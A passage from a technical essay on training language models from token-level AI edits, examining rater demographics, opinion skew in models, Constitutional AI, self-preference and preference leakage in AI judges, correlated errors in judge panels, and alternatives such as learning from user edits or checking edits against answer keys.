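These experiments concern reward models, which do a different job from editors, but they are relevant to methods that train a network on the edits. The classifier in *TLCR* began as Llama-2-7B, so its rewards for new answers may reflect Llama's preferences as well as GPT-4's. A swap test that compared only the edit labels would not detect this influence.

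### Who were the raters?

Even if the labels matched the raters' preferences perfectly, they would reflect the preferences of a fairly small group. Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through two online platforms, and at an early stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than by how they judged the responses. They later found that raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

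A survey covered 28 of these selected workers and 115 from the wider pool:

| | Selected workers | Wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 46% | 52% |
| White | 68% | 82% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 82% | 59% |
| Aged 55 or over | 0% | 16% |
| College or graduate degree | 71% | 64% |

The dataset also simplifies what the raters expressed. They could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. In the harmlessness half of the base data, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The other response was only less harmful, so it wasn't necessarily a good example for an editor to follow.

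Less information is available about the raters for later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a statement from Anthropic about Claude 3 and notes a similar one for Claude 4. The Claude 3 statement describes the tasks of Anthropic's data workers and mentions several outside platforms that manage the workers, but it doesn't describe who they are.

### Whose opinions do models reflect?

An editor model has itself been trained on human text and human feedback. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The paper scored similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's answers have the same distribution as the group's. OpenAI's davinci, which had no training on human feedback, matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) almost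 equally. The later text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

Overall, the models with feedback training moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. These models are now old, and feedback wasn't the only difference between them. Still, the results show that a model can end up further from most people's opinions after training that was meant to reflect human preferences.

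The pattern varies with the kind of model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on similar questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Three of the seven came from OpenAssistant, the project behind the reward model that FIGA's researchers used to select prompts. In a second dataset, the reward models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Describing a group in the prompt did not steer the reward models away from their existing biases.

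*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites research that found a further skew in models' default answers, which were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Survey opinions differ greatly from choices between synonyms, so this finding doesn't predict how an editor will treat "about". It is more relevant to responses on politics, religion or family life, where an editor's idea of a more helpful answer may follow opinions that neither the raters nor the developer knowingly chose.

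### Revision under written principles

Developers can try to control these influences by writing down the standard a model should apply. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers under written principles. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company has trained Claude models with this approach since 2023. Xu and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as their source for Claude 2, so when Claude 2 edited their responses, its choices probably reflected Anthropic's principles as well as the short request in the prompt.

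Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values. But people outside a company can read and criticise published principles, which they can't do with preferences hidden in an editor's training. Anthropic similarly argues that publishing its constitution lets readers tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended.

The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), applies to Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Claude uses the document to write and rank responses, and Anthropic can then train later models on the results. The written standard therefore enters the training data through a model's interpretation of it, much as an editing instruction does.

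The model contributes more when the standard is less specific. Anthropic's previous constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains the company's reasons, because Anthropic wants Claude to use judgement in unfamiliar situations, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes behaviour. An editor with a rule against invented statistics would know what to do with the claim about 70% of pet owners, but an editor with only a general aim of being helpful would have to decide whether "always" should become "often".

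## What does a good result show when an AI also does the judging?

A good result shows that the judge prefers the trained model's answers, and people may well prefer them too. But in the main papers on training from edits, the judge was the editor model itself or a closely related one. The trained model could therefore score well because it writes better, or because it has picked up habits that the editor and judge share. Experiments have found this kind of bias in AI judges. Early measurements exaggerated it, but it can be as large as some of the gains these papers report.

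### Where the same model appears twice

| | Source of the edit labels | AI judge of the trained policy | Checks without an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TLCR* | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Five people, 100 prompts |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude 2 | Claude | None |
| *Beyond Imitation* | ChatGPT, on prompts that a reward model selected | ChatGPT and the same reward model | Four tests with fixed answers; three people, 30 prompts |

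In *TLCR*, GPT-4 made the edits, scored the MT-Bench answers and judged AlpacaEval, where it compared two policies' answers to 805 questions. It preferred the policy trained with *TLCR*'s rewards to one trained with ordinary PPO in 77% of cases, and to the version with fixed rewards in 61%.

Favouritism could affect the comparison with PPO more than the comparison between the two versions of *TLCR*. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style, a policy trained on its edits has an advantage over one that wasn't. Both versions of *TLCR* learned from GPT-4's edits, so much of that advantage should cancel out between them, unless one version picked up more of the style. Training on GPT-4's edits also doesn't guarantee a higher score from GPT-4. On MT-Bench, a policy trained on the same edits, presented as whole-answer pairs, scored below ordinary PPO.

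With Claude as the judge, the best policy that Xu and colleagues trained on Claude 2's edits had a win rate 5.1 points higher than ordinary PPO's. If the reported margin of 1.8 points is one standard error for each win rate, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A modest preference for Claude-like text could account for much of the 5.1-point gap. The figure for ordinary PPO also comes from the earlier AlpacaFarm paper, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two papers ran their evaluations.

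The reward model in *Beyond Imitation* was used to select prompts that Alpaca had answered badly, supply the reward for the PPO baseline and score the answers to 3,608 test prompts. FIGA averaged 4.62, the better PPO baseline 4.54 and untrained Alpaca 3.96. Using the same model for all three purposes probably helps FIGA's competitors at least as much as FIGA, because PPO trained directly to raise that score. The researchers also used reward scores on the test set to pick the version of another baseline, which imitated the reference answers and reached 4.56.

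The second overlap is that ChatGPT revised Alpaca's answers for training and later rated the trained policies from 1 to 10 on two sets of open-ended questions. FIGA scored 8.6 and 8.3, compared with Alpaca's 7.9 and 7.0. The baseline that imitated the references scored 8.4 and 8.3, so ChatGPT's ratings differ little between the policy that learned from its edits and the one that learned from the references.

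### From agreement with the editor to agreement with people

The 81.4% accuracy of the classifier in *TLCR* measures its agreement with GPT-4. Its agreement with people depends on how often GPT-4's labels match theirs, which nobody measured.

Let $a$ be the share of tokens on which the classifier agrees with the editor, and $b$ the share on which the editor agrees with people. For simplicity, "people" here means one agreed human label for each token. Wherever the classifier agrees with the editor and the editor agrees with people, the classifier must agree with people too. At least one of these agreements fails on at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the tokens, so both hold on at least

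$$1-(1-a)-(1-b) = a+b-1$$

This is the lower bound. For the upper bound, consider tokens on which the classifier agrees with the editor but the editor disagrees with people. The classifier must disagree with people there. If $a$ is larger than $b$, such tokens make up at least $a-b$ of the total, because the editor agrees with people on only a share $b$. The same reasoning works with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so the classifier's agreement with people is at most

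$$1-|a-b|$$

Suppose the editor agrees with people on 60% of tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration. The classifier's agreement with people then lies between 41.4% and 78.6%. Both extremes are possible:

| | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, editor and people all agree | 41.4% | 60.0% |
| Classifier and editor agree, people differ | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| Editor and people agree, classifier differs | 18.6% | 0% |
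| Classifier and people agree, editor differs | 0% | 18.6% |
| **Total agreement between classifier and people** | **41.4%** | **78.6%** |

The classifier's agreement with people is highest if it sides with them every time it disagrees with GPT-4. It may do so sometimes, because it learns averages and can ignore some of GPT-4's one-off changes. But it also learns GPT-4's consistent habits, and nothing in its training makes its remaining errors more likely to match people's judgments. If the classifier's disagreements with GPT-4 were unrelated to GPT-4's disagreements with people, and there were only two labels, the classifier would agree with people on $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$ of the tokens, or about 56%. To guarantee even 75% agreement between the classifier and people, GPT-4 would have to match people on 93.6% of tokens.

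The 81.4% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a minimal edit leaves most tokens unchanged. If four-fifths of the test tokens were neutral and counted towards the score, a classifier that called every token neutral would reach 80%. *TLCR* does not report such a baseline.

### Do AI judges favour their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between two summaries without being told who had written them. The models tended to favour their own. When two models judged the same pairs of summaries, one from each, their average probabilities of choosing their own added up to more than 1. If they had shared a standard of quality, the total would have been 1, so a 70% chance that one model chose its own summary would have meant a 30% chance for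 the other.

GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. But the researchers had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, and they acknowledge that a model can be right to prefer its own text when that text is better.

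Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, addressed this problem with questions that have answer keys. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from such a pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was deserved. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

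That 86% has an innocent explanation. A model that can't solve a problem probably can't judge solutions to it well either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculated

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

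where $s$ is the probability that the judge picks the answer over a better one. In their version of the MATH500 test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%. Only the difference of 20 points is evidence of self-preference, and it rests on just 20 problems.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded this control. The preference reversed for news summaries, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained in translation, in multiple-choice questions and on AlpacaEval, which *TLCR* used. On AlpacaEval, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 favoured its own inferior answers over other models' by 23 points. For open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, however, other AI judges decided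 which answers were inferior.

Another way to separate favouritism from quality is to remove the judge's writing style from the work being judged. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each select 20 story ingredients from the same 200 written sentences. The models scored one another's selections and their own from 1 to 7, and seven of the ten gave their own higher average scores. The advantage fell to 0.003 points once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

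A judge scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was "your own" rather than by "another language model", even when the label was false. Judges of trained policies don't normally see such labels, so any favouritism in their scores would more likely come from the text itself. This fits the finding that self-preference disappeared when every model used the same sentences, although choosing story ingredients also differs from writing answers in other ways.

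### The same answers under different judges

A judge's model family can affect its verdicts even when the judge did not write the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers to 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in total. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three. All the judges saw the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference.

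The Yi judge supported Yi's answers more than their quality warranted. A more obvious calculation would have missed this, because the judge supported Yi's answers about as much as other families' answers. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, so an impartial judge would have supported them less.

Every model family scored higher when the judge came from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. On a smaller set of comparisons, the researchers also accounted for which answer two people had agreed was better, and the effect did not shrink. The average is slightly larger than the whole gain that Xu and colleagues reported over ordinary PPO, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because models from one family share much more than a policy shares with its editor.

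Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the statistical link between family and support fell by 61%. They warn that this doesn't establish a cause, because predictable text may also be better. If familiarity does matter, training on edits could exploit it, because an editor inserts words it considers likely and training makes the policy use more of them.

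Reversing the order of two answers also changed which one the judges preferred in 55.4% of cases. The researchers averaged the results from both orders, which removes a preference for whichever answer comes first but hides some family favouritism, because a pair counts as a tie when the winner changes.

### When a judge scores its own student

The closest parallel to an editor that judges its own results is a model that judges a student trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 to each generate answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. For each pair of students, their two teachers then acted as judges.

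Let $w_{\text{own}}$ be a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and $\bar w$ the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The student's advantage is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}}-\bar w}{\bar w}$$

and the leakage score is the average advantage of the two students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its advantage is 20%. As in the previous study, a student's quality mostly cancels out because the judges compare the same answers.

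With students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on a larger Qwen model gave a similar pattern, so leakage is common but doesn't affect every pair of teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the teacher and the judge were related:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
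| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company and model series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also made a large difference. The leakage score was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only compared pairs of the students' own answers and the students learned from its choices through Direct Preference Optimization. Training from edits lies between these two methods. FIGA makes the policy imitate words that ChatGPT added, which resembles copying a teacher. In *TLCR*, the policy writes its own answers, but its rewards come from a classifier that learned from GPT-4's word choices. Nobody has measured leakage for FIGA or *TLCR*.

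The judges did about as well as guessing at recognising their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable features. In a later test, another model rewrote answers to remove features of style without changing the meaning, and leakage for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing features of wording instead, for example by swapping synonyms, reduced it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, removing features of wording made almost no difference, so a judge's preference for particular synonyms is probably only part of the problem.

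Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge on comparisons that people had already judged, where one answer came from a model they count as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when the student's answer deserved to lose than when it deserved to win, so its mistakes tended to favour the students. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

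Leakage is harder to measure when a judge's scores drive the training, because a model changes for many reasons as it trains. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with paired runs. It trains a student on scores from a judge made to prefer one animal, then repeats the run from the same starting point with a judge made to prefer another. The variation common to both runs was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the effect of the judge's preference, so comparing a trained student only with its starting point could easily misrepresent what it learned from the judge.

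### Is a judge from another company independent?

An unrelated judge would remove the most direct overlap, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Similarity here means how often the two pick the same option, including the same wrong option, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance.

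Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this arises because capable models resemble capable judges, but controlling for accuracy still left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%.

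An editor and a judge can overlook the same error. When Claude 2 corrected the answer about the Earth's crust, it left in the mistaken description of silicon as a mineral group. A judge with the same misconception would miss the error in the revision, and in the output of a policy that had learned to write like it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so better judges may not solve this problem.

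### Votes from people and tests with answer keys

AI judges can still rank models much as people do. Li and colleagues cite a 96.7% rank correlation between Arena-Hard, a test with an AI judge, and people's votes on similarly hard prompts. The judge could favour one model despite this agreement, because a few extra points may barely change a ranking of models with very different abilities. Those points could much more easily change the result of a comparison between two similar training methods.

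The best evidence *TLCR* offers against the charge of circularity is its human test, in which the policy trained with its rewards received 45% of the votes in a choice among four options. Even if the five voters had agreed on every prompt, leaving effectively 100 votes, chance would rarely raise a share from 25% to above 34%. GPT-4's preferences alone therefore don't explain the policy's success.

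The test can't confirm the win rates from GPT-4's judging, such as 77% over PPO, because people chose among four answers instead of comparing two. It also doesn't support the claim that the classifier's labels match human preferences, because people chose whole answers. They may have liked the corrected facts while disagreeing with, or not noticing, many of the words the classifier penalised.

*Beyond Imitation* also includes a human comparison, but it is too small to settle much. Three people compared answers to 30 prompts, and the majority decided each one. FIGA won 22 of the 30 (73%) against untrained Alpaca. Against the baseline that imitated reference answers, it won 17 (57%), which could easily happen by chance.

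Tests with fixed answers give FIGA better support. The average over seven measures includes the reward model's score and ChatGPT's two sets of ratings. On the other four measures, Alpaca averages 41.9, the better PPO baseline 42.9 and FIGA 45.3, so FIGA's lead doesn't depend on AI judges. About 60% of its gain over Alpaca on these four measures comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 33.7 to 42.0. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, it rose only from 39.2 to 40.8. Chen, Zhou and colleagues' improvements in mathematics and question answering were also measured against answer keys.

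Scoring against an answer key keeps the judge's taste out of the result, but it also misses most of what edit labels might teach a policy about style. For MMLU and TruthfulQA, the researchers checked whether the policy gave the correct option a higher probability than the others, without asking it to write an answer. A policy could therefore learn to always write "approximately" instead of "about" without changing its score on either test.

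## What would tie the labels more closely to people?

Having people do the editing would tie the labels to people most directly, but it is expensive, and the labels would reflect whoever chose to edit. Developers can more easily remove needless labels by keeping only the edits that several AI corrections share, or only those that improve a result a program can check. Neither method requires anyone's opinion. Developers with edits from several people can also record how many object to a word, instead of labelling it right or wrong.

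### Keeping only the edits that recur

Goto and colleagues built a correction method that has one model correct the same sentence eight times. ERRANT extracts the edits from each version, and the method applies only those that appear in a minimum number of versions, because an edit that appears just once may be a chance choice rather than the stable tendency shown by an edit in all eight. The researchers set this minimum separately for each model and kind of text. For web pages, which contain few errors, an edit had to appear in all eight versions.

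The table compares a single correction with a unanimous vote on the web pages. The last column is again calculated from precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Unmatched edits per 100 reference edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 29.4% → 40.8% | 63.9% → 52.1% | 153 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.8% → 37.9% | 61.5% → 33.1% | 249 → 54 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 36.0% → 42.0% | 53.5% → 46.8% | 95 → 65 |

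The vote removed between 32% and 78% of the unmatched edits and between 13% and 46% of the matched ones. Llama's large improvement came partly from dropping stray remarks that the model had added after its corrections. Even among edits that all eight versions shared, about 60% had no match in the reference. Some of these may be good corrections that the annotators didn't choose, but they show that a model can consistently make edits that people did not.

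One learner's sentence contained the error "when the semester start" and the British spelling "travelling". Llama corrected "start" but also changed "travelling" to "traveling". The method kept the American spelling when it required four votes out of eight, but not when it required seven.

Eight corrections take roughly eight times as much computing as one, and Goto and colleagues found little benefit in generating more. Other tasks have needed far more samples. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) used a language model to mark errors in translations. People had marked about 9,000 major errors, while the model's most likely outputs marked 18,900. Choosing the output most similar to 256 samples reduced this to 13,100 with one similarity measure but raised it to 20,500 with another. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) trained models on consensus labels of this kind.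 This took ten weeks on 48 GPUs, and about 70% of that time went to generating samples.

### Why a model's votes share its taste

Suppose five independent editors each wrongly change an acceptable word 20% of the time. The probability that at least three of them change it is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2+\binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8+0.2^5\approx 0.058$$

A three-vote rule would cut needless labels from 20% to about 6%. If each editor also corrected 80% of real mistakes, the rule would catch 94% of them.

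Samples from a single model don't behave like five independent editors, because they all come from the same probabilities. What the vote does to a word depends on how often the model changes that word:

| Chance that one sample changes the word | Chance that at least three of five do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting suppresses changes that the model makes less than half the time and strengthens the rest. A model that always changes the same fifth of acceptable words, and never the others, also has an error rate of 20%, but no number of votes will lower it. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states more generally that more samples reduce random variation but not bias. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026),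 a majority vote over three runs of Gemini on questions about videos scored 77.4, below the 78.5 of a single ordinary call, because the runs shared misreadings.

Reasoning before answering may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. If the same holds for editing, a reasoning model would repeat its needless changes more consistently.

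Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A judge made an error when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

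Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. For simulated panels of ten people, it ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

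*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so mixing models is better than retraining or resampling one.

If the errors of five AI editors had a correlation of 0.39, the three-vote rule would reduce needless changes much less, from 20% to about 17% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated votes. This figure is only a guide, because the correlation may be different for editing than for judging sentences. Whatever the correlation, voting doesn't change the editors' shared taste or their instructions, and it doesn't give the raters more influence.

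### Learning from users' own edits

People who use AI to draft emails or code often correct the draft because they need the result. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied how a model could learn from records of these corrections. Each record contains a request $x$, the model's response $y$ and the user's version $y'$. A developer can train the model to imitate $y'$, to prefer $y'$ to $y$, or to write responses that users will edit less.

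Their theory relies on an assumption about how users edit:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

Here $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user changes $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_\star$ is the ideal policy. Suppose two texts differ only in one word, and users change "about" to "approximately" in 2% of cases and make the reverse change in 1%. The ideal policy then writes "approximately" twice as often as "about". Harmless changes cancel out if they are equally common in both directions. But even with human edits, if an editor sometimes replaces "about" and never makes the reverse change, the equation implies that the ideal policy never writes "about", however mild the preference.

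The theory also predicts that imitation works best if users often turn a response into an ideal one in a single edit. It predicts that learning from preferences depends less on such edits, because a partial improvement still shows which version is better, but needs data that cover the kinds of response the trained policy will write.

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summaries and emails, with users who had hidden preferences such as wanting bullet points or a respectful tone. Thorough users edited responses to satisfy all of their preferences, while partial users edited to satisfy only some. The scores below measure how much thorough users edited after training, relative to the length of the response, so lower is better.

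| Training | Summaries, edits by thorough users | Summaries, edits by partial users | Emails, edits by thorough users | Emails, edits by partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

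Imitation greatly reduced how much users edited summaries when the training edits came from thorough users, but barely reduced it when they came from users who edited only partially, as the theory predicts. Training on preferences alone often produced text that repeated itself until it reached the length limit. No method was best in every setting, but choosing among the trained policies during use, based on how much users edited each one's responses, had the smallest worst-case gap from the best result.

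A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simulated the users and made every edit in the training data. The experiment therefore measured how well a policy can learn an AI editor's preferences when someone has written those preferences down. The main pattern held when a Llama model simulated the users during testing, but Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

Earlier work did use people's edits. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained a model on corrections that doctors and scribes had made to AI-written medical notes. A program aligned the two versions, and training made removed words less likely and added or kept words more likely. The penalty for a removed word of probability $p$ was

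$$-\log(1-p)$$

The push on that word's raw score is proportional to $p$, so, unlike FIGA's penalty, it shrinks as the word becomes less likely. Yao and colleagues' method also produced better summaries than Direct Preference Optimization on these human edits.

The comparison program has the same weaknesses when a human does the editing. In one case, a patient said they had no more chest pain, but the AI's note said only "chest pain". The corrected note reads "Denies chest pain." The edit fixes a potentially serious error but keeps both original words, so the program marks neither as wrong.

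Human edits can also teach a model about style. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, from a collection of 1,282. The best model picked the better of two texts 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, where leading general models did little better than guessing. About a quarter of the benchmark came from held-out parts of the same collection, which may have raised its score. In a separate test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's choices 66% of the time. These models score whole paragraphs, so the results don't show whether labels on single words would work as well.

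### Whose edits count?

Users who edit are not a random sample of users. Yao and colleagues had notes from only ten physicians, and trained on notes from seven of them. A larger group can also leave few useful edits. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 42% of the messages from a blank page. When they started from the AI's draft, they kept more than 10% of its text only 43% of the time, so only about a quarter of all the messages kept that much of the draft. A clinician who ignores a draft may dislike it more than one who corrects it, but leaves no edit to learn from.

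An unedited response is just as ambiguous, because the user may have been satisfied, in a hurry or unaware of a mistake. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) deals with a similar problem in other kinds of user feedback. One common correction estimates how likely each response was to receive feedback and gives more weight to feedback that was unlikely. If a user edits only one in ten of the responses they would like to change, each edit counts ten times. The correction can't recover the preferences of people who never edit.

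People also edit for reasons other than error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names and doses, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved information to other sections and cut repetition. A program that labels every removed word as wrong would treat a corrected dose and a moved sentence alike. Learning from users' edits replaces the AI editor's taste with that of the people who edit, but keeps the same comparison rules. The original draft also influences the edits, because people often correct what is in front of them instead of writing what they would have written alone.

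### Checking whether an edit improves the result

When a program can check the final answer, a developer can test an edit by having the policy continue several times from the original text and several times from the edited text. The edit gets a label only if the edited version leads to correct answers more often.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version of this test. A model compared its own wrong solution to a mathematics problem with a correct one, found the first faulty step and wrote a replacement. The researchers kept a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reached the right answer, which left 1,076 problems out of about 4,000. After training on replacements that passed the test, a model succeeded in 7.7% of its attempts at 235 problems, compared with 5.1% after training on unfiltered replacements.

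They also measured what happened on 334 very hard problems when the model continued from different points:

| Starting point | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| After the faulty step | 0.071% |
| Just before the faulty step | 0.073% |
| After the replacement step | 1.56% |

Deleting the faulty step barely helped, while supplying a better one raised the success rate about 22-fold. Like FIGA's results, this is stronger evidence for rewarding the new words than for penalising the old ones.

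A more complete test comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*. SAEPO uses a model's internal features to find similar tokens in different solutions to a problem, and rewards a token when its counterparts appear more in correct solutions than in wrong ones. To see whether such rewards follow the quality of the reasoning, the researchers created pairs of solutions that differed by one small edit:

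1. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved training problems.
2. A larger model chose one step in a solution and either introduced an error or corrected one.
3. The larger model then judged both versions again, without being told which was which, to confirm the change.
4. The small model wrote 32 continuations from the original text and 32 from the edited text, both cut off right after the edited words.

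| Edit | Pairs | Average success rate | Pairs where success fell | Pairs where success rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce an error | 304 | 74% → 17% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct an error | 120 | 15% → 32% | 23% | 62% |

Introducing an error almost always lowered the success rate, but correcting one raised it in only 62% of pairs. A solution can contain other mistakes, and a weak model may fail even after a correct step. A filter based on this test would therefore reject some good corrections.

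It could also accept useless ones, because 32 continuations give only a rough estimate. Suppose an edit changes nothing and the true success rate is 50% for both versions. The edited version would still score higher by chance about 45% of the time. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{32}}=0.125$$

Requiring a rise of two standard errors, or 25 points, would exclude nearly all useless edits. It would also exclude many real corrections, because the average correction in the experiment raised success by only 17 points. Using 128 continuations per version instead of 32 would halve the standard error but take four times the computation, and an answer with ten edits already needs 640 continuations at 32 per version. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gets more use from continuations by having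 the model find its own faulty step, continue several times from there and learn directly from the results. This method consistently outperformed standard Group Relative Policy Optimization on reasoning tests.

### Why mathematics suits this test better than tone

An answer key doesn't depend on anyone's taste in words. Changing "about" to "approximately" in a solution should not change the success rate, so with enough continuations the edit would correctly get no label.

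Tone can't be checked against a correct answer, so someone would have to rate the results to decide whether a gentler phrase improved a reply to a grieving user, and their preferences would then determine the labels. If an AI judge did the rating, the labels would again carry the biases of AI judges. The method also measures how words affect what comes later, so it would miss the immediate harm of an unkind phrase. For example, a solution that insults the reader and then reaches the correct number would pass.

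Checking consequences can remove the editor's taste from labels on mathematics and code, including in methods that already check final answers, such as He and colleagues'. It doesn't provide labels for tone and style, so those must still come from the raters, the instructions or the editor.

### Counting how many people object

If several people edit the same answer, a word's reward can be the negative of the share of editors who changed it, as with the nutshell sentence. But training may still teach the model to almost never use a word that only some of the editors changed.

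Suppose 40% of editors replace word A with word B, and nobody replaces B. If the policy initially used the two words equally often, training with *TLCR*'s KL penalty strength would reduce A to about 2% of uses, even though 60% of editors had accepted it.

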